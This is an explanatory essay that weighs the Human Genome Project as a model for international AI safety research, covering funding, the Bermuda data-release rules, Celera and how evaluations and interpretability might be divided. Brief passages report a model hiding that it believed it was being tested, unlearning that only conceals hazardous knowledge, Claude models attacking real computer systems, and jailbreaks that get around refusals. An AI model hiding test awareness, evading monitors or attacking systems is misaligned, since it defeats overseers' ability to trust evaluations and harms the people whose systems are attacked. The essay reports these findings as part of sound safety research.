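# The Human Genome Project as a model for international AI safety research

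## The Human Genome Project and the people who propose it as a model for AI

The Human Genome Project was an international, publicly funded effort to read the whole of human DNA, and it ran from October 1990 to 2003. A genome is an organism's complete DNA. DNA carries its information in the order of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T, and sequencing a genome means working out that order. The human genome has about three billion of these units, and in 1990 the tools for reading that many did not exist. Green, Watson and Collins, who have each directed the US genome institute, recall in *Twenty-five years of big biology* (2015) that the scientists in charge knew this and started anyway.

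More than 2,000 researchers took part in the Human Genome Project. Laboratories in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany and China did the sequencing. Most of the money came from two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for much of the UK's share. In a study of the project's economic effects, the US research institute Battelle (2011) estimated that the US government spent about $3.8 billion on the project between 1988 and 2003, including $2.8 billion from the NIH.

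The project produced a reference sequence that anyone could use for free. Humans turned out to have around 21,000 protein-coding genes, where some biologists had expected more than 100,000. The cost of sequencing a genome also fell, from about $100 million for the first full genome to an average of $4,905 by July 2014, according to FactCheck.org's *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* (2015).

The Human Genome Project appeals to people who worry about AI because rival laboratories in several countries agreed on a scientific job, divided it up, finished it and gave away what they found. AI safety research, the technical work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, looks like it could benefit from the same approach. The field is broad. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers topics ranging from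 testing systems and estimating the risk of losing control of them to specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does it. Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and a handful of companies build most of them.

But the writers who have argued hardest for a Human Genome Project of AI mostly want governments to build a powerful AI model and give it to everyone.

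### The proposals

Most of the comparisons date from the year and a half after March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In May 2023 Jacy Reese Anthis, a sociologist and statistician at the University of Chicago, argued in Salon that a pause was politically infeasible and that governments should instead pay for a vast amount of safety research. Anthis called this the "San Francisco Project", after the city at the centre of the AI industry, and modelled its urgency on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It would work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

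Anthis mentions the Human Genome Project once in the article, in a list of megaprojects to take inspiration from, alongside the Apollo Program and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but doesn't say what the inspiration would be. Anthis also leaves open how the AI project would be organised. It could be a single sealed-off facility, grants to university safety laboratories with shared infrastructure, or cash prizes, perhaps a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. The grants are the closest of these to how the genome project worked, though Anthis doesn't make that connection.

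*An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seems to date from the same spring, since it treats the open letter as recent. It proposes a collaboration with the scale and urgency of the Manhattan Project and the international character and "humanitarian focus" of the Human Genome Project. The collaboration would look for a unified theory of general intelligence and draft policy for governments. The United States, China, Europe, the UK, Japan and India would fund it but have no say in who runs it.

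Then comes a section headed "Pay to Play". Military-grade security would protect the findings, and only early participants could put them to use straight away. Everyone else would wait for publication, if it came. The author offers this as an inducement, which it might well be, but the genome project published its sequence daily for anyone to use, paying member or not. So the post borrows the project's spirit and drops its best-known rule. (The author also describes the plan as "insufficient, naive, and full of holes", so perhaps one shouldn't press too hard.)

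Martin Goodson, who runs an AI start-up and used to chair the data science and AI section of Britain's Royal Statistical Society, took the comparison much further in an October 2023 talk to the European Commission, which he published as *An AI for humanity* (2023). He draws on a part of the history that the other writers mostly skip. In the late 1990s Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome privately, and in Goodson's telling the public project saved the genome from becoming Celera's property. He thinks OpenAI, which started out open and then closed up, is today's Celera. He proposes a coordinated, publicly funded international project to build an open-source model better than the commercial ones.

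Safety research has almost no place in Goodson's proposal. He agrees that anyone releasing an open model must think about the ethics first, and he points to the genome project's ELSI programme, which spent about 5% of the NIH's genome budget on ethical, legal and social questions. But he calls existential risk, the idea that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its prospects, a "science fiction smokescreen" put up by technology companies. He is also scathing about the UK's plan for an AI Safety Institute that would test Silicon Valley's models, which he says would be like reducing the Human Genome Project to checking Celera's data for errors. So Goodson sees the independent testing of frontier models, a large part of what safety researchers do, as the opposite of what the genome project stood for.

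Lilian Coral, of the think tank New America, made the longest case for the genome project as a model in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, a mid-2024 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Coral objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which she thinks pushes governments towards hoarding the technology. She draws three lessons from the genome project. First, the United States can lead and still collaborate, so it should give AI a budget and a home in one department. Second, governments and companies should hold a meeting like the one in Bermuda in 1996, which set the genome project's rules on releasing data, to settle rules for deploying large language models and keeping them open. Third, public investment need not crowd out private growth.

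Coral wants the project to produce "an open, public LLM" for civic institutions to use. She says that safety matters, and her plan includes money for ethical and legal research. But she rejects the idea that the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to develop standards for testing models, could be the answer, because its focus "is limited to safety and risk mitigation" and it would not build a public AI. She also concedes that AI lacks the clear endpoint that let the genome scientists declare their work complete. This is a serious difficulty for safety research, though it may not matter much for a public model.

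Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, is concerned instead that universities can't afford to train the largest models and so can't study them. His essay, which seems to date from 2024, proposes an "AI telescope", the largest computing centre on Earth, where academics could build the most powerful systems and study their safety. He expects it to cost more than $100 billion, and perhaps $1 trillion over a decade or two. He bases the idea mainly on CERN's Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope. He mentions human genome sequencing in only half a sentence, as an example from biomedicine of many laboratories working together. Baldi cites existential threats as a reason for countries to cooperate, but an institution built to train the most powerful AI in the world would compete in frontier AI as well as do safety research.

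### What the safety literature uses instead

Academic writing on AI governance gives the Human Genome Project some attention as a model, but not much. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts the possible models into seven types. For one type, joint research, it gives four commonly cited examples: CERN, the fusion reactor ITER, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project.

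When they discuss proposals for safety research, though, they no longer mention the genome project. The main proposal is the AI Safety Project, which Lewis Ho and co-authors put forward in 2023. It would give safety researchers computing power, engineers and access to companies' models, and the review compares it with CERN and ITER. Other writing from the period also omits the genome project. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports a budding interest in global safety research "akin to CERN or ITER". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists CERN, the space station and ITER as the megaprojects behind the idea of a "CERN for AI", a shared international AI laboratory. The 2026 Singapore report argues that competitors should cooperate on safety, and compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing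 for customers.

No one appears to have published a detailed plan for a genome-style project in AI safety research, including in 2025 and 2026. Two detailed arguments for public AI models cite the genome project as a precedent, and some people concerned with safety mention it in passing. The project may still be a good model for safety research, but its advocates haven't made that case, so the case has to rest on how the project worked.

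### Some problems with the history

Several of these writers also get the project wrong, in ways that make it look easier to copy.

Maas and Villalobos pass on the biggest mistake from other authors, whom they don't name in their text. Those authors want every country in the United Nations to belong to an international AI collaboration from its first day, and they cite the space station and the genome project as earlier ventures that worked this way. But only six countries did the sequencing for the genome project, while the UN had well over 150 members throughout, and the space station is a partnership among a few space agencies. If anything, the precedent supports a small group of countries that already have the laboratories and the money.

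Coral writes that "governments agreed" in Bermuda to release DNA data within 24 hours, but Green and colleagues say that the heads of the major research groups made the agreement. The difference matters for anyone planning a similar meeting on AI, because a few dozen scientists who mostly depend on public grants can bind themselves to a rule more easily than governments and private companies can.

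Coral and Goodson disagree about Celera. Coral says it ran a "complementary industry-led program", while Goodson treats it as the enemy. Battelle's report also calls the private effort complementary, and it lists the same six professions as Coral, from biologists to engineers, in the same order. Goodson is closer to the truth about the rivalry, but he gets the order of events backwards. He says that the public project resolved to sequence the genome and release the data daily in order to stop Celera. But the project began in 1990, its scientists agreed on rapid release in 1996, and Celera didn't announce its plans until 1998. The scientists therefore committed to openness when no single company was racing to finish the whole genome, whereas AI researchers who wanted to copy them now would be starting with the race well under way.

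### The 141-to-1 return

Coral says that the $3.8 billion Congress spent on the genome project led to $796 billion of economic impact, a return of more than 141 to 1. If that were a fair estimate of the return on this sort of public science, it would be a strong reason to fund almost any plausible imitation.

Battelle calculated the number in a study paid for by the Life Technologies Foundation, the charitable arm of a company that sold sequencing equipment. Its team converted the $3.8 billion into 2010 dollars, which makes $5.6 billion, and divided $796 billion by that. The $796 billion came from an input-output model, essentially a large table of what each industry buys from every other. The model estimates how much further business a given amount of spending creates among suppliers and in the shops where employees spend their wages.

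In the model, the genome project's own $5.6 billion generated $16.8 billion of output, or $2.98 for each dollar. Another $7.2 billion of federal genomics research, from 2004 to 2010, generated $21.5 billion. The remaining output, about $758 billion or roughly 95% of the total, came from the genomics industry. The industry figure includes genomics companies from 1993 onwards and a share of the drug industry's research, which the team assumed had reached 20% by 2010.

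Economists objected as soon as the report appeared. Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University told Drake for *What is the Human Genome Worth?* (2011) that the report counted the salaries of the people who did the sequencing as a benefit rather than a cost. Martin Grueber, who co-wrote the report for Battelle, defended the model as the best way to get a "big-picture sense" of the project, but accepted that the team had not examined what else the money could have done. FactCheck.org later pointed out that the report counts costs only up to 2003 but benefits up to 2010, and leaves out what other countries spent.

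In 2013, Battelle updated its estimate of the total benefits to $965 billion. That is a return of $178 per dollar spent on the genome project alone, the figure that The Scientist reported. The return on all federal spending on genomics, $14.5 billion, is about $66 per dollar, the figure FactCheck.org prefers. Goodson compares "nearly $1 trillion" in benefits with a cost of "about $4 billion", which would be a return of $250 per dollar. He seems to have combined the later estimate of benefits with the original cost, not adjusted for inflation.

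Even the $66 figure depends on the assumption that there would have been no genomics industry without public money. Battelle's evidence for this is mostly interviews with leading figures in the field, some of whom said the industry would not exist without it. But Battelle says it starts its count in 1993 because private firms were moving into sequencing, and it names Celera among them. If Goodson is right that Celera was about to take control of the genome, someone would have sequenced it anyway. In that case the public project bought free access to the sequence, and perhaps got it sooner. Those benefits could be worth a great deal, but less than the industry's entire output.

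The smaller figure of $2.98 is more reliable but even less informative. Federal genomics research after 2003 has exactly the same multiplier, because Battelle modeled both as generic "scientific R&D services". An AI safety laboratory with the same budget would also have a multiplier of $2.98, even if it discovered nothing. This does not make the genome project a poor investment, and Weinberg himself called its value "unquestionable". But the case for a safety project would rest largely on the accidents it prevented, which an input-output model does not count.

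## How the genome work was divided, and whether AI safety research can be

The Human Genome Project could divide its work because DNA is a long line of letters that scientists can cut into pieces. They copied pieces of about 250,000 letters into bacteria, which multiplied until there was enough of each piece to study. Covering the genome's three billion letters takes 12,000 pieces of that length, and more in practice because neighbouring pieces have to overlap. The scientists then worked out where each piece belonged on the chromosomes, the separate packages that human DNA comes in. With this map, they could give a laboratory a chromosome, or part of one, to read on its own.

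Birney (2021) recalls in *The International Human Genome Project* that Japanese and German groups sequenced chromosome 21, Japanese groups also contributed to chromosome 22, and French scientists sequenced chromosome 14. France had already supplied the genetic map, a set of landmarks along all the chromosomes. Having partners abroad was partly a matter of principle, but it also helped scientists argue for money at home.

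The centres worked to a common standard of accuracy, so a finished letter of DNA was equally good whichever laboratory produced it. Funders could therefore count the letters each centre finished, compare costs and move work from slow centres to fast ones. Birney recalls that after Celera announced its plans, the public project left most of the work to four large laboratories in the United States and one in the UK, except for chromosomes 14 and 21.

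Countries did very unequal shares of the sequencing. China, for example, joined only in 1999 and did about 1% of it. An international AI safety project could presumably divide its work just as unevenly and still succeed, though one that began in the middle of an AI race might never divide the work at all.

Once the genome had been divided among laboratories, someone also had to put it back together. Green and colleagues admit that the project's leaders realised rather late how hard this would be. A small group of computational biologists had to join thousands of segments, which the laboratories had assembled separately, in a matter of months. They managed it because everyone knew what the assembled genome should look like.

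### The objections in 1990

Many biologists opposed the Human Genome Project. When the idea came up in the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology. The geneticist David Botstein warned a meeting in 1986 against "mindless big science", and the audience agreed with him. In 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to researchers across the United States urging them to protest against "a waste of national resources". He and the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis testified against the project in the Senate that July.

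Critics of the Human Genome Project worried most that it would use up the grant money of individual researchers. Davis thought those researchers would sequence the genome anyway, working as they always had. Others thought the project was too narrow to be worth the money. Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher at MIT, pointed out that very little of the genome codes for proteins, so most of the sequence would probably reveal little.

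Baltimore and Botstein soon changed their minds and helped build support. Baltimore's estimate would have been about right if sequencing technology had stayed as it was in 1985, but the technology improved so fast that the work took about 15 years. Issues in Science and Technology judges all the objections "seriously misguided" in retrospect. That seems a little harsh on Davis, since nobody tested leaving the genome to individual researchers.

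Critics can make all these complaints about AI safety research too, and the genome project's success is some reason to discount them. But Rechsteiner and his opponents, who disagreed about whether a sequenced genome was worth having, at least agreed on what it would be.

### What would count as finished

Alignment researchers agree less about their goal than the genome project's scientists did. In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, a 2023 article for Vox, Kaushik and Korda criticise loose comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons and reject the idea of a Manhattan Project for alignment. In a passage quoted in *International AI Institutions*, they say the original Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas AI safety has ten thousand researchers with "ten thousand different ideas" about what the goal is and how to reach it. They conclude that no large government project could massively speed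 up the research. Their objection also applies to using the genome project as a model, because it too had a single goal.

*Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), a paper in the journal Mind & Language, argues that people who talk about "solving" alignment often assume that it is either solved or unsolved, that it is mainly a technical problem, that a solution is realistically achievable, and that researchers could clearly specify one. Any of these assumptions may be false. The paper also warns that this way of talking may push society towards building and deploying AI faster than is responsible. If governments believe that a well-funded project will deliver alignment by a certain date, they may let companies plan for more powerful systems on that date.

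Someone might reply that the genome project's finishing line was partly a convention too. The scientists declared the work complete in 2003 with some stretches still unread. Birney explains that the technology of the time could not sequence the centromeres, the highly repetitive regions near the middle of many chromosomes, and a full end-to-end sequence came out only around 2021. The project's leaders chose a standard they could meet and stopped when they had met it. On this view, safety researchers could do the same by agreeing on a list of tests that a model has to pass.

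AI safety researchers could draw up such a list of tests, and it might be very useful, but passing the tests would not mean the problem was solved. Nobody was harmed because the reference sequence lacked a centromere, whereas a behaviour that the AI tests leave out may be the one that causes an accident.

### Dividing up the tests

Laboratories can divide some parts of AI safety research even if nobody can divide alignment as a whole. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are an obvious candidate. One country could test whether models help with cyberattacks, another whether they help with biological weapons, and each could test in its own languages. If the countries shared test sets and reported scores the same way, their results would be about as comparable as the output of the sequencing centres.

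The scores may not measure what they are meant to. Unlearning methods try to make a model forget hazardous material. Researchers can test them with WMDP-cyber, a shared set of cybersecurity questions that a model should answer badly if it has forgotten the material. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models treated with these methods and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A laboratory could therefore report steady progress on the agreed score while its models remained as dangerous as before.

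A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases, found before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. Unlike a chromosome, which has the same sequence whether or not anyone is reading it, a model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. This doesn't make shared evaluations a bad project, but a funder who moved money towards the laboratories with the best scores, as the genome funders could, might end up rewarding the wrong work.

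### Mapping a model's internals

Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, is the part of AI safety research that looks most like sequencing. A model is an enormous but finite set of numbers, organised into layers of small units called neurons. In principle, one laboratory could explain the neurons in the first few layers, another those in the next few, and so on until they had explained them all.

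Anthropic's interpretability team long had a similar ambition, which was to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult and partly because Anthropic needs help sooner. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems, and people have wanted to know why, so the team spends time on investigations.

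Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) described the team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems it could work on directly.

Two teams with privileged access to frontier models have stopped treating the full map as their main goal. This is fairly strong evidence against founding a genome-style project on it, but it is weaker than it looks because some of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. A company that needs working monitors next year will naturally drop a project that might take ten years. Governments can fund slow work that companies won't, so one could read the same announcement as an argument for a public mapping project.

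Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the map is easier to draw than people had thought, which would also matter a lot if he is right. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that models pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. Most of the field had believed this for years, so researchers thought they had to train a second model to untangle the first before they could study it. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, about 90% of the units examined had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

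Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages shift with the threshold for what counts as one job. Other researchers responded to the essay with both praise and scepticism in October 2026. But Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, also think that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In their tests, neurons, which need no extra training, detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. This suggests that a catalogue of neurons would be useful but would not replace the other tools.

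If Cammarata is right, researchers would have work to divide and could roughly measure progress by the number of neurons explained. China would also have a bigger part than it had in the genome project, since Chinese companies made both Qwen3 and Kimi K3, a much larger model in which Cammarata reports similar results. The work would still differ from sequencing in two ways.

The first human reference sequence was useful for a long time because people's DNA is so similar. Birney says that for much of the genome "any human" makes a reasonable reference. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and a neuron in one model may not have the same function as the neuron in the same place in the next. Shone and Dunlap found that further training on a finished model reuses the functions its neurons already had, so a map of those neurons would keep some value at first. Even so, a project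 on the genome's 13-year timetable would have to keep starting again unless its methods carried over from model to model, in which case the methods might be more valuable than the maps.

It also isn't clear that countries would need to divide the work. Cammarata wants to run experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing much of the labour. If agents can label millions of neurons, the project needs computing power and people to check the results rather than six countries' worth of laboratories.

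Meanwhile, researchers can learn about a model without mapping it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one AI module to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the second module succeeds, the description must have kept much of the information. They used this method to find the unspoken suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so they checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's monitors now use tools that turn internal activity into text, though these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

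### The Alignment Project

International funding for alignment research already exists, but it is organized differently from the genome project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The money comes from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, investors, and AI companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million. The researchers stay where they are rather than moving to a common laboratory.

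The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the institute sometimes gives more. It planned to open a second round of applications in the summer of 2026.

At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the fund's £27 million is about $36 million, or roughly a hundredth of the $3.8 billion that the US government spent on the genome, even before adjusting for inflation. More money would close that gap, but it would not give the 60 projects a common product. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a way to make the results of AI training more predictable. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit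 founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. All three projects could succeed without anyone knowing how to combine their results, or whether they needed to be combined.

One advantage of this is that the Stanford project can fail without damaging the economists' work, whereas if the French scientists had failed, the genome would have been missing chromosome 14. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* defends a broad portfolio on the grounds that nobody yet knows which approaches will last as AI improves. On this view, Kaushik and Korda's ten thousand ideas are a reason to fund many of them. That's right as far as it goes, but it gives up the genome funders' best management tool, which was the ability to pay for results they had already counted. The Alignment Project has to choose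 mostly from proposals, using experts' opinions about relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team.

Limited access also makes AI safety research harder to divide. The genome centres could all get human DNA, but OpenAI points out that some alignment research depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which independent researchers often find hard to get. Although The Alignment Project offers some grantees computing resources, a government can't assign a university part of a model to study if the developer keeps that model private.

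### Setting aside a share of the budget

One part of the genome project, the ELSI programme, had no defined endpoint. Its researchers studied questions such as how to protect people's privacy and prevent discrimination. The programme's 5% share of the NIH's genome budget would come to around $140 million, nearly four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Green and colleagues call it the largest investment in bioethics ever made, and regret that most large biology projects since have had nothing like it.

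In October 2023, after a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, scientists from China and the West called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Their statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), also asks governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The signatories included Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

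A third is more than six times the ELSI share, but the two figures cover different things. ELSI researchers studied what society should do about genetics and weren't expected to make the sequencing machines work. The Ditchley signatories mainly want to fund technical research that would make AI systems safe, so they naturally ask for more. The NIH could also set aside its 5% itself, while the Ditchley scientists could not compel companies to do anything.

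Neither requires anyone to say when the work will be finished, so for alignment a fixed share of spending is a more promising model than the division of chromosomes. The hard part would be checking how the money is spent. An accountant could easily tell a bioethicist's grant from a sequencing machine, but OpenAI describes much of its safety work as "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". A company that wanted to reach a third could get some of the way by relabelling existing work.

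## The Bermuda Principles and what AI safety researchers could share

In Bermuda in February 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project's laboratories agreed to put their DNA sequence online, in principle every night. This let the project's funders see what they were paying for. If AI safety researchers followed the same rule, some of their findings would help almost everyone, but others would mainly help attackers.

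### The meeting in Bermuda

About 50 people met for four days at the Hamilton Princess Hotel: scientists who mapped and sequenced DNA, computing experts, and officials from governments, charities and companies. The Wellcome Trust sponsored the meeting and chose Bermuda because it was more neutral than Britain or the United States. The laboratories still had 99% of the human genome to sequence, and they worried about wasting money by sequencing the same stretches twice. A 1992 US rule let them keep results private for six months, which gave them time to check for errors, get ahead of other scientists and file patents.

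*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of releasing data daily to biologists who studied *C. elegans*, a tiny nematode worm. They had long shared results before publication so that laboratories in different countries could build on each other's work. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis had led the sequencing of the worm's genome, and in Bermuda they proposed the same practice for human DNA.

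Under their rule, once a laboratory's computers had assembled a continuous stretch of rough sequence longer than 1,000 letters, the laboratory would release it automatically on its own website, preferably the same day. Sulston and Waterston chose 1,000 letters as the shortest stretch likely to be accurate, and the delegates raised it to 2,000 in 1997. Finished sequence, which could contain at most one error in 10,000 letters, went straight to the public databases: GenBank in the United States and its partners in Europe and Japan, which copied each other's data every day.

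Some scientists hated the idea of releasing data every night. Maynard Olson of the University of Washington had expected the proposal and boycotted the meeting. He later said that a laboratory needed more than a day to "figure out whether or not the machine was running properly". One delegate said that people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Sulston replied that the nightly data was only a preview, which anyone could ignore. The delegates then voted by a show of hands. The vote was unanimous according to the official accounts, but Olson, who wasn't there, doubts that even a majority was in favour.

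The delegates also agreed that nobody should patent raw sequence whose function was unknown. Daily release helped prevent such patents, because an inventor usually can't patent something that is already public. The delegates did not object to patents on a gene once someone had worked out what it did, and many hoped that free data would lead to more such patents.

### How the funders enforced the rules

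The NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release of sequence data a condition of their grants. The NIH could not forbid patents, because a 1980 law, the Bayh-Dole Act, lets universities patent what they invent with public money, so it told its grantees that raw sequence was "inappropriate material for patent filing" and that it would monitor their patenting.

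The laboratories also put pressure on each other. Each had to announce which regions it planned to sequence, and from 1997 it could reserve only about three times as much as it had released the year before. A laboratory that withheld its data could therefore reserve less of the genome the next year. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the system "punishment by public humiliation".

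Germany, Japan and France found the rules hardest to accept, partly because of their patent laws. In the United States, inventors had a year after publication to apply for a patent. Many other countries had no such grace period, so scientists there could lose the right to patent even a well-understood gene by publishing it before they applied.

The German research ministry had allowed scientists to keep their data confidential for up to six months, and had promised eight drug and chemical companies a further three months with it before the public saw it. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome work, and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that Germany was not really taking part in the Human Genome Project if it had such a policy. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless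 he could publish at once. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted the sequencing groups from its policy.

In Japan, a government agency held finished sequence for about three months while it was checked. After another stern letter, the Japanese scientists reached an unwritten understanding with the agency that let them comply with the Bermuda Principles. The French national centre followed the rules for its own projects but could not promise the same for its collaborations. China had to accept daily release before it could join the project.

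Even the willing laboratories often missed the daily deadline. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only once a quarter, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the daily standard was partly an aspiration. This suggests that the exact deadline mattered less than the expectation of early release and the threat of exclusion. But nobody has comparable power over the companies that build frontier models, which is a problem for the Bermuda-style meeting that Coral wants. A public funder could at least require the safety researchers it pays to publish quickly.

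Later agreements kept the principle of rapid release but dropped the daily deadline. In 2003, a Wellcome Trust meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, extended it to "community resource projects", which set out to produce data or materials for other scientists. Data producers had complained that others might publish discoveries from their data first. The Fort Lauderdale report therefore called on users to credit the producers, and on funders to support the databases. Meetings in Amsterdam in 2008 and Toronto in 2009 extended early release to other kinds of data, including protein data. Geneticists still don't publish everything, since patients' records and identifiable genomes raise privacy problems.

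### Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced the company that became Celera Genomics. He said it would sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project, and suggested that the public scientists could sequence the mouse genome instead. Celera would skip the slow work of mapping, break the whole genome into fragments and have computers put them back together. It planned to release data every three months, sell subscriptions to its database and patent some of the genes it found.

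Some critics called for an end to federal funding, and Congress held a hearing that June. Collins used the Bermuda Principles to defend the public project. He pointed out that the project released its data within 24 hours, whereas Celera's owners could abandon their promise at any time. Celera never released its data quarterly as promised, and most users had to buy an expensive subscription to see more than a million letters of it.

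Celera could also use everything the public project published, and did. Goodson's public AI model would have the same problem, because OpenAI, which he sees as today's Celera, could learn from it without giving anything back.

The public project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003 and aimed to produce a rough draft first. Patrinos brokered a truce, and in June 2000 Venter and Collins stood beside President Clinton at the White House to announce a tie. The two teams published their drafts a day apart in 2001.

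Daily release began before Celera existed, so it did not begin as a way to stop the company, as Goodson claims. The claim is partly right, though, because companies were already seeking patents on gene fragments in 1996 and the delegates in Bermuda wanted to block them. Venter attended at least part of that meeting. Sulston and Waterston also wanted to check quality and avoid duplicated work, as they had with the worm. Waterston thinks Celera's arrival made the agreement much more important, which is probably why people remember Celera as the cause.

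### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera held the genes it sequenced first as intellectual property for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and anyone could use them. The economist Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared later research and product development on these genes with that on genes the public project had released from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced both by 20 to 30%, and that the effect lasted after the restrictions ended.

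Williams's result is the best evidence for openness from the sequencing of the human genome, but it is easy to read too much into it. She asks what would have happened if Celera's genes had always been public. Without the hope of selling access, Celera might not have sequenced them, and scientists would have had to wait for the public project. Her result therefore shows the harm of restricting data that already exists, but it does not show whether the world would have been better off without Celera.

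Nor did she test the 24-hour rule. Maxson Jones and colleagues credit the "daily-sharing framework" with a 20 to 30% gain, but a delay of a week or a month might have done no measurable harm. (A loss of 20 to 30% also isn't the same as a gain of 20 to 30%. If Celera's genes produced 20 to 30% less, the public ones produced about 25 to 43% more.)

Patents may hinder research less than restrictions on access do. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later innovation. One possible explanation is that a patent discloses the sequence to other scientists, whereas Celera charged them to see it. If so, AI companies could do more good by letting outsiders read their safety findings than by giving up ownership of them.

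### Evaluation results

Suppose a government institute has just tested whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. If it publishes the scores within a day, the model's customers and other governments learn about the danger sooner, and outside researchers can look for mistakes. The risk of embarrassing the developer is hardly a reason for secrecy. Olson's objection is more serious, because a faulty test could make a dangerous model look safe, and people might rely on the result before anyone noticed the error. Sulston's answer should work reasonably well here, provided the institute marks early results as provisional and people don't use them to approve a release.

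Sharing the test questions is riskier. If the institute publishes them, they may end up in the data that developers use to train their next models, which could then score well without being any safer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point to other problems. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get it to perform as well as possible, and others may be able to use the same techniques to improve the model's performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to build a model with that ability, because they can use it to measure their progress. Tests concerning biological or nuclear weapons may also contain information that governments want to keep secret.

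The institute could publish most scores quickly and share the questions and methods only with people who need them. Outsiders would then have to take some of the scores on trust. The genome laboratories faced a similar problem, and planned to swap raw data and reassemble each other's sequence to look for errors. OpenAI and Anthropic did something a bit like this in 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's models. However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that they tested only models that were already public.

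### Ways around a model's safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around the refusals, known as jailbreaks. Publishing a new jailbreak within a day, as the Bermuda rule would require, would help other developers check their own models for the same weakness. But it would be reckless, because attackers could use the jailbreak immediately, while the developer might need weeks to fix it. The people harmed could be members of the public who had never used the model.

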